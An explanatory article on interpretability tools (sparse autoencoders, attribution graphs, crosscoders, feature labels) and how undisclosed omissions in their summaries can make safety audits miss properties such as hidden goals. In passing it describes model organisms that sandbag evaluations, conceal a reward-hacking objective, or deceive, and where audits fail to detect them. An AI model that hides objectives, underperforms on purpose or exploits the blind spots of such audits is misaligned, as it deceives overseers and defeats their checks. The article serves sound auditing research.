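# What Interpretability Summaries Leave Out and How Omissions Mislead Safety Audits

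## What interpretability tools measure and what they show

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, produces text by multiplying and adding very large quantities of numbers. Its developers design the training procedure, but they do not write those numbers and cannot tell what they mean just by looking at them. Interpretability researchers build tools that turn the numbers into something a person can understand, such as a short list of concepts, a diagram, a score or a paragraph of text.

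AI companies increasingly use these tools in audits, which investigate whether a model has a dangerous property such as a hidden goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models completely, but over the past year has moved toward work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Every step from raw numbers to readable summary discards information, and an auditor who does not know what was discarded can wrongly conclude that the model lacks a property because the summary does not show it.

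### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Researchers also use this word for a single number in the list. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain. They hold the information the model is working with at that moment, but nobody can read it just by looking at the numbers.

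Researchers first tried to interpret individual units, or neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) recounts that early work found neurons that lined up well with recognisable concepts, and later work found many that respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. The natural unit of study would then be a direction, a fixed pattern of proportions across the whole list of numbers in an activation. An activation can contain more or less of a given direction. A feature is a direction that a tool treats as one unit and that researchers hope stands for one concept.

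The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. In the notation of *Mood Matters* (2026), it first encodes an activation $x$ into feature values and then rebuilds the activation from them:

$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, then $\hat{x} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$.

The function $\sigma$ sets most feature values to zero. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions the SAE has learned, and together they make up its dictionary. Training penalises the SAE for reconstructing its input badly and for using many features at once. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated interpretation fails, puts the usual dictionary size at 16,384 to 262,144 features, far too many for people to inspect by hand.

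After training, a feature has an index number but no name. Researchers therefore collect evidence about it, mostly passages of text on which it is active, and prompt another language model to describe what the passages have in common. The resulting phrase is the feature label.

Some researchers have recently argued for going back to neurons. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent, which suggests that the model's predictions depend mostly on a small share of strong activations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, point out that neurons, unlike SAEs, need no extra training. This removes one source of information loss, but others remain because they still choose their neurons partly from top-activating passages and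 automated descriptions.

### From features to circuits

An SAE describes a model's state at one layer, but not how the model reached that state or what it does next. To study those steps, researchers use a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* explains that SAEs are impractical for this purpose because an SAE feature usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear behaviour, and tracing effects through all of them produces circuits too large to study.

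Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this to produce attribution graphs. An attribution is an estimate of how much one component contributed to another or to the output. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to rebuild. The weight of the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

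$A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$,

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ the strength of the connection. To make these effects add up neatly, the method holds the model's attention patterns fixed. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between tokens, so the graph records what moved and leaves out why the model moved it.

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter, then to features for saying "DAG".

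A graph of this kind is a hypothesis, because the transcoder imitates the model's layers and may reach the same output through a different computation. Researchers test it by ablation (switching off or replacing a component to see what changes) or steering (raising or lowering a feature's value). Ameisen and colleagues tested their graph for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph suggested that some features track the last digit while others track the rough size of the answer. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, much as the graph implied.

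### One activation, from recording to summary

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model repairing software recognises that the task is a test. The auditor chooses a set of prompts, a layer and a token, perhaps the last token before the reply, and records the activation there. The recording leaves out all other prompts, layers and tokens. If the model recognises the test only after opening the third file, a recording made before the reply will not show that recognition.

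Next the SAE encodes the activation, turning a list of perhaps four thousand numbers into perhaps sixty thousand feature values, nearly all of them zero. A concept that has no feature in the dictionary gets no value of its own. The zeros also lose information, because a feature that almost fired gets the same value as one unrelated to the text. The dictionary itself depends on its training text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists biased datasets among the common ways SAEs fail, and notes that no general theorem yet guarantees that the recovered features are a model's complete set.

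The active features reconstruct the activation only approximately. The difference, $x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error. Later layers take this error as input along with the rest of the activation, but it has no label and does not appear in a list of features.

About a hundred features may still be active on the token, so the auditor keeps only the strongest, say the top twenty. This assumes that the strongest features matter most. Ameisen and colleagues tested a similar assumption and found that a feature's estimated influence through the graph predicted the effect of ablating it significantly better than its activation strength did. The auditor's list can therefore omit a weakly active feature that has a large effect.

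A label replaces a feature's graded response to thousands of varied passages with a few words. Arithmetic is a rare case where researchers can check labels thoroughly, because they can plot a feature's response to every sum of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues did so and found numerous mistakes in labels they had written from text examples alone. For instance, they had labeled one feature as responding to sums ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels for most of what auditors care about, such as refusal or deception, cannot be checked this exhaustively.

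Finally, the auditor summarizes the findings in a graph or a sentence. A full attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so software removes the nodes and edges with the smallest estimated influence. Researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram of the part they find noteworthy. A newer method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), doesn't use features. One model describes an activation in text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. With either method, the final summary usually leaves out the underlying numbers and the weaker paths.

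### What "not shown" can mean

If the auditor's summary doesn't mention tests, the researchers may have searched where the tool would have registered them and found nothing. In one such search, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and checked every feature in the dictionary, but none was active on all twelve. The model can plainly say "during", but the dictionary had divided that ability among many narrower features, each active on only some of the prompts. Even a careful search that finds nothing is therefore direct evidence only about the dictionary, and any conclusion about the model is an inference.

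Something may also be missing because the tool could not detect it, in which case studying its output for longer would not help. Ameisen and colleagues asked the same model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The attribution graph for its answer traced "B" to a feature that fires on tokens following "(b)". The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because that step runs through attention, which the method holds fixed. They suspect that the same limitation explains why the word "National" seems to have almost no influence in the "DAG" example.

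A tool may also register something that its display leaves out. In the multiple-choice example, Ameisen and colleagues said that they had removed a direct path from the token "B" and some features for saying "B" to keep the picture simple. Ranked lists also leave out features, but less explicitly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes exercises in which one team tries to identify models that deliberately underperform on evaluations. In one such model, a feature related to refusal was among the most active on evaluation questions but missing from the top twenty on ordinary control prompts. This contrast is useful as a weak hint, and the paper treats it as one. However, absence from the top twenty alone doesn't show whether the feature ranked twenty-first or never fired.

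These situations call for different responses. If a display left something out, an auditor can recover it from the saved data. If the tool can't detect something, the auditor needs a different tool. If a proper search found nothing, the remaining question is which prompts, layers and dictionary it covered.

### Finding something and ruling it out

Omissions do little harm in exploratory research, because a researcher looking for a mechanism needs only one good lead, which an experiment can then confirm or refute. For example, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They traced the drop to the interaction between harm-related features and a single refusal feature, and steering against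 the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 percent. Their feature dictionary surely missed things, but the result still holds, and the remaining 7 points roughly indicate how much of the drop the explanation doesn't account for.

Claims that something is present also need this sort of testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis detected responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. It cites reports that several interpretability methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. Researchers can at least test a falsely reported feature by ablating it, which they can't do with a feature the tool never returned.

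An audit often has to support a negative claim, that a model has no hidden goal or does not deceive. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, asks of a search that finds no misalignment, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He thinks the tools may well demonstrate misalignment, but that failing to find it is little evidence that it is absent.

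The arithmetic of a clean result bears him out. Let $p$ be the auditor's initial probability that the model has the property, and $m$ the chance that the tool misses it when it is there. If the tool never raises a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

$\dfrac{pm}{pm + (1 - p)}$.

If an auditor starts with a 10 percent probability that a model has a flaw, a clean report from a tool that misses one flaw in ten lowers that probability to about 1 percent. A clean report from a tool that misses nine in ten lowers it only to about 9 percent, so the auditor learns almost nothing. The two reports can look identical. Researchers can measure the miss rate, $m$, only where they already know the answer, which is one reason they train model organisms, models with a deliberate and known flaw.

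One reader of Nanda's post suggested avoiding the problem by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9 percent of it, they could leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Nanda replied that the field now uses "understood" too broadly. An SAE's reconstruction still carries the exact value of every feature, and features may not mean exactly what people think they do, so unwanted computation could pass through the part that researchers believe they have explained. He allowed that a stricter definition might fix this. As in the auditor's example, the rebuilt activation retains details that the label leaves out.

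Leaving things out is a fault only when the omission isn't disclosed. An attribution graph with every edge would be useless, and Anthropic says it wants plain-text explanations because the older tools already require trained readers. "We found no sign of deception" and "no feature with a deception-related label was among the twenty strongest at layer 30 on 500 prompts" may rest on identical evidence, but only the second gives readers enough detail to ask about other layers, such as layer 31.

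## Activation strength and the examples behind a feature's label

A finding such as "no feature with a deception-related label was among the twenty strongest" depends on how the auditor measured strength and on how well the labels describe what the features respond to. Feature displays often rescale or omit activation values, and most labels come from the few passages on which a feature is most active. An auditor who sees only the display and the label learns little about the feature's weaker activity, which accounts for the great majority of its firings.

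### How displays lose magnitude

To show what a feature responds to, researchers print passages of text and colour each token by the feature's activation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, left inactive tokens white and used orange for the strongest activation. When the deepest shade marks each feature's own maximum, the colour shows the activation as a fraction of that maximum, not its absolute size. An activation of 0.5 in a feature with a maximum of 1 gets the same shade as an activation of 50 in a feature with a maximum of 100.

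The two features may differ greatly in effect. If all the directions in the dictionary have length 1, the feature at 50 contributes a hundred times as much to the SAE's reconstruction as the feature at 0.5. The colours can even make the weaker contributor look stronger. A feature at 1 out of a maximum of 1 appears in full orange, while a feature at 10 out of a maximum of 100 is almost white, although it contributes ten times as much.

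Printing raw values solves this only if the features' direction vectors have equal lengths. An SAE can make a feature's value smaller and its direction vector longer without changing the reconstruction, so Templeton and colleagues define a feature's activation as its value multiplied by the length of its direction vector. Some tools discard magnitude even earlier. Natural language autoencoders, for example, rescale every activation to the same length.

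On/off counts lose more information than colours do, because an activation of 0.01 counts the same as one of 50. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a small one-layer model and found a feature for Arabic script. Of the tokens on which the feature was active, 81 percent were in Arabic script. The share was 25 percent where the feature was barely active and 98 percent where its activation exceeded 5. A reader who sees only the count learns the 81 percent but not this range. Weak activations were still evidence of Arabic script, since only 0.13 percent of the training text was in it, but they were much poorer evidence than strong ones.

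Labels usually don't state how strongly a feature activates, and whoever writes them sees mostly strong activations. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for grading feature labels, reports that one well-known method bases each label on the five most activating passages and another on ten to twenty. If a feature fires on 10,000 tokens, twenty examples are 0.2 percent of its activity.

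### Precision and recall of a label

Suppose the label "deception" fits all of that feature's top 20 firings. An auditor then draws 200 of the 10,000 firings at random and finds that the label fits 40. The estimate is that it covers 20 percent of firings, with a standard error of

$\sqrt{\dfrac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx 0.028$,

or about 3 percentage points. The true share probably lies between 14 and 26 percent, so the feature fired roughly 8,000 times on text that the label does not describe. The perfect score on the top 20 gave no hint of this.

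The share of a feature's firings that fit the label is the label's recall. Its precision is the share of label-fitting text on which the feature fires. If $F$ is the set of tokens on which the feature fires and $L$ the set that the label fits,

$\text{recall} = \dfrac{|F \cap L|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \dfrac{|F \cap L|}{|L|}$.

These definitions follow *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), which treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines the terms the same way. Puri and colleagues reverse the definitions because they treat the feature as a detector of the concept. Bricken and colleagues use other terms.

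| Quantity | Oikarinen and colleagues; Huang and colleagues | Puri and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firings that fit the label | recall | precision | specificity |
| Share of label-fitting text on which the feature fires | precision | recall | sensitivity |

A reader who compares a "precision" from one paper with a "precision" from another may therefore be comparing different things.

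Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate precision and recall with a neuron that fires on pictures of pets. They imagine a test set of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "dog" has perfect precision, but its recall is only 0.67 because the neuron also fires on the cat. The label "animal" has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.5 because the neuron doesn't fire on half the animals. Someone who looked only at the pictures that activate the neuron would find nothing wrong with "animal".

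Most human tests of labels show raters the most activating inputs and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that such a test measures only recall. It also leaves out weaker activations, as well as inputs that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. Puri and colleagues found a language-model feature whose label has the same fault as "animal". The feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" and was labeled "belt". The label fits the passages that activate the feature, but new sentences about belts don't reliably activate it.

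When an audit finds no deception, recall matters more than precision. If the auditor relied on a single feature, the chance of missing deception that is present is one minus the feature's recall on that kind of text. A feature that fires on a tenth of deceptive passages misses the other nine-tenths, however well its label fits the passages on which it fires. Features labelled for deception have failed to fire while a model lied. Templeton and colleagues found recall hard to measure because it requires a fair sample of text about the concept. They ran a basic check instead, in which their Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

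Testing a label on a few random passages as well as the top examples can still miss its errors. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". A common scoring method has a language model use the label to predict the neuron's activations on five top passages and five random ones, then correlates the predictions with the real values. The label is wrong only on passages containing "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5 percent, so the faulty label almost always gets a perfect score.

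Oikarinen and colleagues tested this weakness on real neurons. They took correct labels and doubled the number of inputs marked as matching each one, choosing the extra inputs at random. This change should lower any sensible score. Correlation fell for 99.9 percent of neurons when it was calculated across all inputs, but for only about 60 percent when it was calculated on 25 top-activating and 25 random inputs.

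The effect on published labels is large. Huang and colleagues examined 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with prediction scores of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6 percent of the model's neurons reached. Average recall was 0.50, meaning about half of the firings did not fit the label, and average precision was 0.64. The neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in one test sentence but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 labels, those with higher prediction scores were not better.

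### What weaker activations contain

Anthropic's researchers examined weaker activations as well as the top examples in both of their early SAE papers. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals, and a blinded annotator scored samples from the intervals. They did this because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to just one when people see only the top examples. Features scored much better than neurons, and strong activations matched the annotator's interpretation better than weak ones.

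Sampling evenly across intervals is a good way to see a feature's whole range, but a plain average of the scores would overstate recall for most labels, because usually few firings fall in the top intervals. Calculating recall over all firings requires weighting each interval's score by the number of firings in it.

A poor match at low activation can also result from limits in the test. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues used an automatic test for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. At lower activations, the test results often didn't match the feature's activity. In all but two of the mismatches they displayed, the feature was responding to DNA in a form that the test didn't recognise, such as groups of letters separated by spaces.

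In 2024, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four Claude 3 Sonnet features fit the feature's proposed label. The strongest activations all fit closely, and the fit declined as activation weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded weakly to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transit infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. The researchers had picked these four features because their meanings were clear, so labels for typical features may well fit worse.

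The decline has several possible explanations. Weak activation may mean that the model is less sure the concept is present, or that the text is only related to the concept. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong. An auditor who sees a deception feature active at a tenth of its maximum would need to know which explanation applies, but can't tell from the activation value alone.

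Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned, because they expected very weak activations to mean little and the largest ones to affect the model most. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of their paper, accepts that the bridge feature represents the bridge when its activation is very high, but objects to treating a feature as equivalent to its highest-activating examples. In the discussion of that critique, one reader explained why this matters for circuits. If a later feature combines the bridge feature with one for positive sentiment, a researcher who understands the bridge feature only at high values can't explain the combined feature when both inputs are weak. The discussion also includes a proposal to hide every activation below about half of a feature's maximum. This would make the remaining activations easier to interpret, but a reader who wasn't told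 the cut-off would mistake the hidden ones for zeros.

Tigges and colleagues ablated weak neuron activations, and their average result supports Templeton and colleagues. But an audit that relies on average prediction loss can miss changes in rare behaviours, because the loss may barely change even when a rare behaviour changes completely. Ameisen and colleagues also found that a feature's activation strength was a poorer guide to its effect than the feature's estimated influence.

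How much of a feature's activity fits its label depends on whether firings are counted equally or weighted by strength. In the example with 10,000 firings, suppose the 2,000 that fit the label have an average activation of 10 and the other 8,000 an average of 1. The label then covers 20 percent of firings but 71 percent of total activation (20,000 out of 28,000). Bricken and colleagues weighted the Arabic feature's firings by strength and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. Both percentages are correct, so a reader needs to know which one a report gives.

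Puri and colleagues measured labels more broadly in 2025. For 1,000 random features from one layer of each model or SAE they studied, they had a language model rate passages from the strongest activations and from lower percentiles. One of their measures, purity, is close to 1 when strong activations occur only on text that expresses the labelled concept. Labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of features, had an average purity of 0.60 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.56 for one with about 65,000. Purity averages over many thresholds and depends on the mix of passages sampled, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60 percent of firings fit the label. The scores do show that many labels miss much of what activates their features.

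They also found that selecting labels for high prediction scores can lower purity. Among labels from an automated method for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the highest-scoring tenth had lower purity than the labels as a whole. Giving the labelling model 50 top passages instead of 5 raised average purity on SAE features only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.71. The extra passages were still among those that activated the feature most strongly. Puri and colleagues cite earlier work in which labels written from a random sample of activating passages covered more of a feature's behaviour than labels written from top examples, which were more concise but left part of it out.

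### The text behind the examples

Top examples also depend on which text researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran BERT, an early language model, on four collections of sentences and read the ten most activating sentences for each neuron they examined. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages opened with a date and described an event, and those from novels described people pulling things out of coats and briefcases. Each of these sets alone would have suggested a clear label.

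Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across 25 neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 percent of the top-ten sets for neurons, compared with 14 percent of sets of random sentences. But they also saw one in 82 percent of the top-ten sets for random directions, which had no expected meaning. The researchers attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges its activations. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

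This experiment mainly concerns the choice of text, but it is also relevant to activation strength. When the researchers compared the top ten activations from two collections, the ranges overlapped 38 percent of the time. In the other cases, one collection's top ten were all weaker than the other's, so a label based on the two collections together would have ignored them.

Templeton and colleagues took the example passages for their SAE features from two public datasets, which contain none of the user-assistant conversations used to fine-tune Claude. They warned that the examples may not clearly show features specialised for such conversations, which auditors often care about.

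### Averaging over tokens

An auditor who wants a single number for a whole response or conversation has to combine a feature's values from many tokens, usually by averaging (or "pooling") them. If a feature has the value $s$ on $k$ tokens and zero on the rest of a text of $T$ tokens, its average is $ks/T$. A feature with a value of 10 on five tokens averages 1 over a 50-token answer but only 0.05 over a 1,000-token conversation, even though it fired just as strongly in both.

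In 2026 an independent researcher studied a model organism based on Llama 3.3 70B, which other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system while hiding that objective. Each of 3,573 prompts had one response that concealed the objective and one that confessed it. The researcher averaged the activations at layer 50 over the tokens of each response and passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 features. After a correction for the number of features tested, 43 were significantly more active when the model concealed its objective. This effect disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of the response alone.

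Dilution is probably the cause, and the order of the steps may have made it worse. Because the SAE zeroes small values, a feature that fires strongly on five tokens may not register in the average of a thousand. The SAE came from the original model, the researcher did not ablate the features, and one feature listed as significant has a p-value above the stated threshold. These weaknesses make it less certain that the features are related to concealment, but they don't explain why the result changed with the pooling.

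Taking the maximum instead of the average preserves a short signal, because the maximum is 10 in both the short answer and the long conversation. Huang and colleagues did this for phrases that span several tokens. But a longer text has more chances to contain a stray high value, so false alarms become more common. An auditor can report both the average and the maximum, with the number of tokens each covers.

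### Features wrongly marked as new

The same researcher also ran the original Llama model on the responses to see which differences came from the deceptive training. One feature distinguished the two kinds of response in the trained model but hardly at all in the original. Another distinguished them better in the original than in the trained model, so whatever it responds to was present before the deceptive training.

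A crosscoder is designed to make this comparison for a whole dictionary at once. It resembles an SAE, but learns one dictionary for two models, typically a base model and a version tuned for chat. Each feature has one value for a given text and two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation. Researchers compare the lengths, or norms, of the two directions:

$\Delta = \dfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \dfrac{\|d^{chat}\| - \|d^{base}\|}{\max(\|d^{chat}\|, \|d^{base}\|)}\right)$.

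A result of 0.5 means the directions are equally long. A result of 1 means the base model's direction has zero length, and researchers have taken such features to be concepts that chat tuning introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this inference often fails. The cause is the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. For each feature, it adds the feature's value multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its base and chat directions. If a concept is present in the base model but weaker there, a short base direction would slightly improve the reconstruction but also increase the penalty. Training can then shrink that direction to zero, leaving the concept in the base model's reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

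In a second fault, which they call latent decoupling, the crosscoder learns a chat-only feature for a concept and rebuilds the same concept in the base model from other features. In the simplest case, it uses just one other feature, with the same value $f$. The penalty is then $f\|d^{chat}\| + f\|d^{base}\|$, the same as for a single shared feature, so the penalty does not push training toward the shared feature.

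To detect both faults, Minder and colleagues calculated the amount of each supposedly new feature that best reconstructs the base model's activations, and divided it by the corresponding amount for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both. They calculated the ratio separately for the reconstruction and the reconstruction error, which let them tell the two faults apart. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features appeared chat-only based on their norms, but most had at least one of the faults.

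Training the crosscoder to keep only the features with the highest activations across each batch of text, instead of penalising length, largely removed the problem. The norms then became a good guide to which features were chat-only, and these included one for false information and several for different triggers of refusal. An auditor who relied on the older method could have blamed chat tuning for something the base model already contained, because the crosscoder had turned a small quantity into an exact zero.

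### When top examples are enough

Top examples remain a sensible place to start. They take little compute to find once the activations are stored, and they often show a feature at its clearest, as they do for the Arabic and Golden Gate Bridge features. Templeton and colleagues defend their use by arguing that features are inactive on most text, so an explanation needs to cover the cases where they activate. Strong activations also matter most in the one-layer model, because a feature's influence on the output grows roughly in proportion to its activation. Bricken and colleagues expect the same to hold in larger models but say they have no conclusive argument for it.

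Top examples are enough for choosing which features to investigate, provided that an experiment such as steering or ablation follows. They are also enough for interpreting an activation about as strong as those behind the label, in similar text. To treat a weak activation as a sign of the labelled concept, an auditor also needs the label's recall at that strength, which is the share of such activations that the label correctly describes. To treat a lack of activation as a sign that the concept is absent, an auditor needs the label's precision, which is the share of text matching the label on which the feature fires. Precision can't be measured from activating examples alone, because it also depends on the text where the feature did not fire.

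Fuller tests used to be too expensive for routine use. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that testing one label on every image in a dataset, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but may contain no example of a rare concept. They therefore sampled more heavily from images that activated the neuron and that a cheap model predicted would contain the concept, then reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This cut the number of images needed about thirtyfold.

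Rater error was the other obstacle. The raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time, so if 10 images in 1,000 contain a concept, single ratings would yield about 9 correct detections and 129 false ones. Combining several ratings with a prior estimate of the concept's likelihood cut the cost about another fivefold. In total, the study's cost fell from $108,000 to $720. These savings come from vision models, with test concepts as clear as "lizard". Raters would take longer to judge whether a passage of text involves deception, and they would probably disagree more often.

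## Negative values and suppressed features

Even an accurate label describes only the text on which a feature fires, but a model's behaviour can also depend on negative values and on features that stay off. Summaries lose this information at different stages. A tool may record a unit's negative activation as zero. A chart of what caused an answer may include only the causes that favoured it. A graph of active features leaves out any feature that mattered because something kept it off.

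### Neurons that go below zero

Whether a neuron can take negative values depends on its activation function, the formula that turns its input into its output. Many older networks used the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. GPT-2 uses a smoother function whose lowest value is about −0.17, so its neurons barely dip below zero. Many recent language models have gated neurons instead. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, give the formula for those in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

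$\phi = \text{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z) \times (w_2 \cdot z)$,

where $z$ is the list of numbers that enters the neurons' layer, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned weights. The SiLU function leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can have either sign. If $w_1 \cdot z$ is 4, the gate gives about 3.9. The activation is then about 7.9 if $w_2 \cdot z$ is 2, and about −7.9 if it is −2.

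A neuron acts on the model by adding a fixed output direction, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running state. An activation of −7.9 therefore changes that state as much as 7.9 does, but in the opposite direction. A list sorted from highest to lowest activation would put the neuron at −7.9 at the very bottom, below thousands of neurons near zero. Averaging over tokens can also hide its effect, because 7.9 on one token and −7.9 on the next cancel out.

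Early automated labelling left out negative activations. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 from lists of tokens and activations. Choi and colleagues explain that the researchers had put these activations on a scale from 0 to 10. This lost little information in GPT-2, whose neurons have almost no negative range, but on a gated neuron the same scale could hide half of what the neuron does.

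Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce therefore collected the passages on which each neuron had its highest values and those on which it had its lowest, and had a model describe each set separately. They labelled all 458,752 neurons of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about 4.6 cents each. One neuron had its lowest values on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and elsewhere in the Pacific Northwest, and its highest on passages that mention the eastern Sierra and East Coast beers. A reader who had only the label for the highest values would think of it as an "east" neuron and mistake its strong response to Puget Sound for inactivity.

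Choi and colleagues found that the positive and negative ends are often related, but that isn't enough to work out one label from the other. Both labels also come from extreme examples, so they may not describe weaker activity on either side of zero.

### Why SAE features stop at zero

SAE features have no negative side to label, because the encoder removes it. The encoder's function $\sigma$ usually takes one of three forms. ReLU sets negative values to zero, JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, trace all three to one optimisation problem. The ideal list of feature values $z$ for an activation $x$ would minimise

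$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - (Dz + b)\|^2 + \lambda R(z)$,

where $D$ is the dictionary, $b$ a constant offset, $R(z)$ a penalty for using features and $\lambda$ the weight of that penalty. An SAE's encoder amounts to a single step of a standard method for solving this problem, with weights learned in training. Each of the three functions corresponds to a different penalty, and all three penalties include the condition that no value in $z$ is negative. Sparsity does not require this condition, since a list can consist almost entirely of zeros and still contain a −5.

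The condition matters because many concepts have two ends, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. If a model represents the two ends as opposite movements along one direction, an SAE needs two features to capture them. It may learn only one, in which case text at the other end gets the same zero as text unrelated to the concept. For example, if a dictionary has a feature for candour but none for its opposite, the candour feature would be zero for both an evasive answer and a recipe.

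Zhu and colleagues propose a function, AbsTopK, that keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero, whatever their sign. If the values are 3, 1, 0.5 and −4 and $k$ is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps −4 and 3. To test whether a single feature could now cover both ends of a concept, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used "man" or "woman". One feature was positive on "man" and negative on "woman".

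They trained all three kinds of SAE on four small open models. AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error than the other two at most levels of sparsity and outperformed them on seven probing and steering tasks. They also steered two of the models towards safer behaviour, then measured resistance to harmful requests with HarmBench and general knowledge with MMLU. Higher scores are better on both tests. They compared the SAEs with difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on examples without a concept from the average on examples with it. This method needs labelled examples and uses both ends of the concept by design.

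| Steering method | Qwen3-4B, layer 18: HarmBench | Qwen3-4B, layer 18: MMLU | Gemma2-2B, layer 16: HarmBench | Gemma2-2B, layer 16: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 52.2 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 79.1 | 75.0 | 69.8 | 48.2 |
| TopK SAE | 78.2 | 75.2 | 70.2 | 48.5 |
| AbsTopK SAE | 81.3 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 51.0 |
| Difference in means | 80.6 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK improved on the one-sided SAEs by only about 1.5 to 3 points on HarmBench. The benefit was larger for Gemma's general knowledge, where steering lowered the score by about 1 point instead of about 4.

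The reconstruction result may not hold generally. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AbsTopK rebuilt activations worse than TopK in the language model Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2. It suggests that differences in training may explain the conflict. It also notes that negative values effectively double a dictionary's capacity for the same number of parameters. Some of the advantage Zhu and colleagues found may therefore come from the extra capacity.

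Two-sided features also make reports harder to read. A value of −6 on a feature labelled "man" means something different from a weak activation, and a top-twenty list sorted by value would leave it out. Such features need a label for each end and need to be ranked by absolute value.

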